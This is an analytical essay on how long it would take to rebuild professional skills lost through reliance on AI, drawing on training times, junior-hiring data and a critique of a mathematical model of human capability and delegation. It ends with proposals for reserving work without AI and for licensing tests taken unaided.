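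No study of AI has yet measured savings, meaning how much faster people relearn a skill than they first learned it. The randomised experiments described here tested people straight after they had used AI, so they don't show whether any loss of skill was temporary or lasting. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would alternate between periods of working with AI and without it. Repeated unaided tests in each period would show how fast a skill fades and how fast it comes back.

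Only people who once had a skill can regain it faster than a beginner would learn it. Suppose a skill takes a beginner four years to learn and a former expert two years to relearn. If nobody else can teach the beginner, he has to wait for the former expert to relearn it first, so he needs six years in total. Once the last former experts have retired, nobody still working can regain the skill faster than a beginner.

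## How long it would take to rebuild capacities eroded by AI

Nobody has measured how long people take to recover a skill they lost to AI, so the time needed to train a beginner has to serve as a rough upper limit. That time is also the right starting point for estimating recovery from a more serious loss, in which experienced people retire and too few beginners have learned to replace them.

### Training one expert and refilling a profession

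An American gastroenterologist, the type of specialist who performs most colonoscopies, spends four years at college, four at medical school, three in a hospital residency and usually three more in specialist training. Software engineers have no official point at which they become senior, but Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, required at least six years in the industry for senior status, or ten years including a four-year degree. Teachers of either skill first need some experience of working alone, which the table assumes takes another five years.

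| Profession | Years to train an expert | Years to train a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Senior software engineer | 10 | about 15 |
| Gastroenterologist | 14 | about 19 |

These times range from two and a half to nearly five terms of office, but all are shorter than a generation. A country that had lost all its teachers would need longer. If it sent its first new teachers abroad for training and they then trained others, the whole process would take about 25 years for engineers and 33 for gastroenterologists.

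Refilling a profession takes longer than training one person. Suppose 1,000 software engineers start work each year, become senior after six years and retire after 35 years. The profession then has 35,000 members, 29,000 of them senior. If employers then hire 40% fewer beginners for ten years, 4,000 fewer people enter the profession.

The hiring cut causes no shortage of senior engineers for the first six years, because everyone who reaches that level in that time started before it. After ten years, 1,600 are missing, or 5.5%. Even if hiring then returns to normal, the shortage keeps growing until year 16, when it peaks at 4,000, or 14%. How long it lasts depends on how many beginners employers hire after the ten years of reduced hiring.

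| Beginners hired each year after the decade | Years until the number of seniors is back to normal |
|---|---|
| 1,000, as before | 35 |
| 1,200 | 26 |
| 1,400 | 16 |

If hiring only returns to normal, the gap lasts until the people recruited in the years of low hiring reach retirement age. A government that waits for a visible shortage before acting will start late, and later governments will face the worst of the shortage.

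The faster recoveries also assume that the remaining seniors can train the extra beginners, which is plausible if 14% of seniors are missing but not if 90% are. If each senior can train one beginner at a time and training takes six years, the number of seniors can at best double every six years. At that rate, ignoring retirements, a profession with a tenth of its seniors left would need about 20 years to recover, and one with a hundredth left would need about 40.

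### How far entry has fallen

The 40% fall is Raymond and Dillon's estimate for junior software engineers at firms that adopted an AI coding assistant (*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, 2026). They studied 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of American programmers and already kept their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Dillon's employer, Microsoft. From January 2023 the firms could add GitHub's assistant, Copilot, but large companies find it much easier to buy new software during a scheduled contract review. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, so which firms had an early opportunity to adopt it was largely down to chance.

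A year after its review, a firm was hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff than firms still waiting for theirs. Many firms did not adopt Copilot at the review, so the effect on firms that adopted it because of the review must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that those firms hired 29% fewer technical staff overall and about 40% fewer junior software engineers. Hiring of experienced engineers did not fall, and departures did not rise.

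This is the best evidence so far that AI reduces entry, but it does not show that the whole profession is taking on 40% fewer beginners. Beginners whom large firms turn away may find work at smaller ones or in other technical jobs. But the data end in mid-2025, before two of Copilot's main rivals offered versions for large companies, so newer tools may have had a bigger effect. Hiring was also falling for other reasons. At firms that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

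Researchers disagree about how much AI has reduced employment among young workers in particular. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes one study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that junior and senior job postings in such occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, which suggests a general slowdown. Even a parallel fall harms the training pipeline, because most senior people stay in their jobs when there are fewer openings, while some potential juniors never enter the profession. The resulting gap is the same whether AI or high interest rates caused it, but the cause affects how long the gap keeps growing, because interest rates come down again.

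Figures for whole economies show a smaller effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), national studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and total employment, although other research found losses among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the group RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), it found 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because employers had not hired people in the first place. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings that were entry-level was 3% to 8% below its recent average. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the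 missing jobs.

If entry fell by only 5% for ten years, the profession in the example would be short of at most 500 senior engineers, or 1.7%, and few people would notice. But total postings have shrunk along with the entry-level share of them, so openings for beginners have fallen by more than the share has. In the survey behind *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), the most common answer was that AI would make no difference to firms' entry-level hiring, but 31.3% of firms expected AI to reduce it and 5.5% expected AI to increase it.

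Beginners may also decide to stay away. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. One respondent feared that universities would buy a professor AI tokens instead of paying for a postdoc who costs twenty times as much. The researchers describe the survey as an informal temperature check. It spread through mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and many who say they are less likely to stay will stay. Almost all of them replied before 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, so their views may have changed since.

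Those who do enter a profession may learn less than their predecessors did. Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates. They concluded that seniors now give AI the small fixes and routine coding that once taught juniors the trade. The researchers recruited only 14 people, through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common this pattern is. If it is common, counting beginners will overestimate how many experts a profession will later have.

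Managers may be slow to notice the loss. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI's output makes a firm appear to have replaced its staff's abilities, while the people who could check or repair that output become scarcer. Rohde offers no new data, and some of his evidence concerns coding tools that newer ones have surpassed. But the hiring example has the same delay, since six years pass before the first senior engineer is missing.

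### A model in which recovery takes centuries

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much gloomier conclusion with a mathematical model. They argue that a society that delegated a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to regain it. In the model, *H* is human capability on a scale from 0 to 1, *D* is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, and *K* is the AI's capability. They change over time as follows:

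d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first equation, people learn at a rate *α*, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and faster if they already know something. Without the small number *ε*, normally 0.01, a complete beginner could never learn. People forget at a rate *β*, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, they delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*γ* measures how strongly they respond) and when others delegate (*D̄* is average delegation, and *δ* is the social pressure).

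Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who started with a capability of about 0.8. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90, so they place a critical threshold near 0.85. Without random variation, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing would remain stable until *K* reached 1. The threshold is lower in the simulation because random variation makes some people dependent, and others follow.

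They also estimated *K* for real AI models by dividing each model's exam scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in 2025. By that measure, AI passed the 0.85 threshold more than three years ago, so it is too late to use it as a warning level. If the threshold is real, skills should already be collapsing wherever people delegate freely. The small losses measured so far neither confirm nor refute the threshold, because the studies were short and exam scores are a poor guide to how well an AI does a whole job.

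The claim about centuries does not follow from the equations. If people stop using AI altogether, *D* is zero and the first equation becomes d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*). The time needed to get from no capability to a level *h* is then

ln[(*h* + *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *h*))] / (*α*(1 + *ε*))

Park and colleagues say recovery from 0 to 0.5 takes about 2,000 time units when *α* is 0.05 and *ε* is 0.01, but the formula gives 92. Their figure equals 1/(*αε*), the time full recovery would take if people kept learning at their starting speed. Learning speeds up as people improve, so the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*.

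| *ε* | Units to recover from 0 to 0.5, by the formula | 1/(*αε*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 20,000 |

In the same paper, Park and colleagues also give recovery times of 28.0 units when *ε* is 0.25 and 77.8 when it is 0.01. The formula reproduces these almost exactly if people start from a capability of 0.01 instead of zero, so these shorter figures contradict the 2,000. Each tenfold cut in *ε* adds about 46 units, just as each tenfold cut in the number of teachers added 20 years to the time needed to regrow a profession.

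Park and colleagues do not specify the unit of time, so 92 units could be short or long. If the unit is a month, recovery takes less than eight years, or about two terms. If it is a year, recovery takes 23 terms, and a recovery effort with a 90% chance of renewal each term would have about a 9% chance of being completed. Training times suggest that recovery would be closer to the shorter time. If a complete beginner who practises full-time reaches a capability of 0.9 in ten years, *α* must be about 0.67 a year. People who had lost everything would then also need ten years, and cutting *ε* to 0.001 would lengthen this only to about 13 and a half years.

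In the model, delegation can last indefinitely. People who delegate everything never practise, and as long as the AI is better than they are, each of them has a reason to keep delegating. The dependency is therefore a choice, though a hard one for individuals, since an engineer who gave up AI to relearn her trade, for example, would be competing with colleagues who still used it.

She would not have to give it up completely. If *D* stays fixed and *ε* is negligible, people with almost no capability improve if they do more than *β*/(*α* + *β*) of their tasks themselves. This has the same form as the minimum share of working years in an interrupted repair. With the paper's standard values of 0.05 for *α* and 0.03 for *β*, the minimum is 37.5%. Capability would settle at about 0.41 if people did half their tasks themselves and at about 0.85 if they did four fifths.

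These numbers illustrate how the model works but are not forecasts, because the model rests on very little data. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in education, medicine, navigation and aviation, each from a single observed decline. For aviation, they treated the finding that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability. For medicine, they used the Polish colonoscopy study and assumed that the doctors had worked with AI continuously, although the doctors did 47% of their examinations without it. No estimate comes from people regaining a skill after giving up AI, which would be the most important data for forecasting recovery.

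Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is good, but many other things changed in schools between 2003 and 2022, and they accept that the fit does not establish a cause. They call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model, and claims that the damage is irreversible should be treated with the same caution.

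*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is more speculative still. It simulates governments that hand decisions to AI and lose the ability to question it, and estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. This assumes that capacity shrinks by 8% a year through delegation and by another 9% through disuse. Other rates give estimates of 8 to 12 years or 40 to 50 years. The loss is irreversible by assumption, because the main equation has no term for learning and capacity can therefore never rise.

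### Whether AI could speed up the repair

AI might also teach people the skills it has displaced, which would shorten the training times used so far. There is little evidence for this yet. The AI tutor in the Turkish school experiment did not clearly improve exam results, but it used GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed, and a few mathematics lessons are weak evidence about ten years of professional training.

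Some stages of training would be easier to shorten than others. If AI tutors halved a gastroenterologist's eight years of college and medical school but left the six hospital years unchanged, the total would fall from 14 years to 10. Simulated patients might shorten the hospital years too, if medical boards accepted them. But faster learning may not last. Yu and Moon cite research by the psychologists Manu Kapur and Robert Bjork, who found that people often remember more when they have struggled with a problem first. A good tutor could leave the struggle in, but that would save less time.

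AI could make a bigger difference where no human teachers are left. A model that can do a task and explain it would let people learn the skill after the last expert had retired, much as the accountants relearned their work from an offline copy of the program they had lost. This would remove the strongest reason for calling the loss irreversible once the last experts retire. But whether people can relearn a skill this way depends on why they want it back. If the supplier has cut them off, they need a copy of the model they can run themselves, and if they have stopped trusting the model's answers, they cannot safely learn from it either.

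### Whether the capacity needs restoring

Some lost capacities are not worth restoring. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone wants a programme to revive the skill. In Verbruggen's terms, AI is a good substitute if people value what a skill achieves more than they value having it. A patient wants the polyp found and may not care whether the doctor or the AI spots it first.

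This argument is weaker if the supply of AI is insecure. A hospital whose doctors cannot read scans without one company's software has to accept that company's prices and depends on it staying in business. But retraining the doctors is an expensive way to gain independence. A second supplier, or a model the hospital runs on its own computers, would remove most of the risk much sooner.

The ability to check the AI is harder to replace. Somebody has to recognise a wrong answer, and a second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. Checking a sample takes far fewer people than doing all the work, so a profession could shrink a lot and still keep this ability. But the checkers would have to be experts, and they would need successors.

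Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that dependence on AI can be harmful even if the AI is reliable and serves people well. He compares a society that leaves its decisions to a benevolent AI to a person under legal guardianship, and holds that no benefit can make up for the loss of autonomy. This is persuasive for decisions about how to live or whom to vote for, but not for every skill. People who rely on surgeons and pilots are not less free for it, since they can usually change surgeon or refuse the operation, while a person under guardianship cannot dismiss the guardian. Krook's argument therefore applies most strongly where people have lost the ability to stop relying on AI, and in those cases the time needed to rebuild lost skills matters a great deal.

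Rapid change in AI makes all these estimates less certain. A student who starts college in 2027 aiming to become a gastroenterologist will qualify in about 2041, and nobody knows what the job will involve by then. A government could spend three terms restoring a profession, then find it was no longer needed. But the damage can also come quickly. Junior hiring fell within a year at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied. When a loss is quick, its repair is slow and the future need is unknown, there is a good case for paying a moderate sum to keep the choice open.

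### Reserving some work for people

One way to preserve a profession's skills is to have at least some of its members do part of their work without AI. If 10% of senior members keep their skills and can teach, the profession can regrow about 20 years sooner than if only 1% do.

Park and colleagues cite two notices in which the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends, but does not require, that pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low. The notices may not cover the mental skills that had faded most among the pilots Casner and colleagues tested. For example, a pilot who steers by hand with the map display on gets no practice in navigating without it.

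In mathematics, a respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues proposed giving PhD students suitable small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's own first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed. Such projects would require few resources, but supervisors would have to resist getting the answer from AI in an afternoon, and journals would have to keep valuing such papers.

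Park and colleagues simulated the effect of reserving different shares of work, with the AI's capability at 0.9.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Average capability at the end |
|---|---|
| none | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that reserving 20% of working time, or one day a week, for work without AI leaves people with 92% more capability than reserving none. But people in the simulation began at about 0.8 and still lost more than half of that under the 20% policy. Only the 40% policy kept them above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient. That policy means two days a week without AI, which is a lot to ask of an employer.

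No trial has tested whether setting aside some practice without AI preserves skills in people who otherwise use it. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests it might not. If AI caused the fall in detection there, the doctors' skills declined even though they did nearly half of all examinations without it. Practice may also work only if people expect to be tested on it.

Reserved practice could also harm the patients it is supposed to protect, since a doctor working without AI may miss a growth that the software would have marked. For scans, a simple remedy is to have the doctor read the scan and record an opinion before seeing the AI's. This keeps both the practice and the safety check, and shows how often the doctor would have been wrong alone.

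Few firms are likely to reserve work for people to do without AI voluntarily. A firm that does so works more slowly than its rivals, who can then hire away the people it has trained. A professional regulator could put every firm in the same position by requiring people to pass a regular test without AI to keep their licence. Unlike a training subsidy, this rule would not need renewing every year. The regulator could also see from the results whether skills were fading, long before there was a shortage of senior people.
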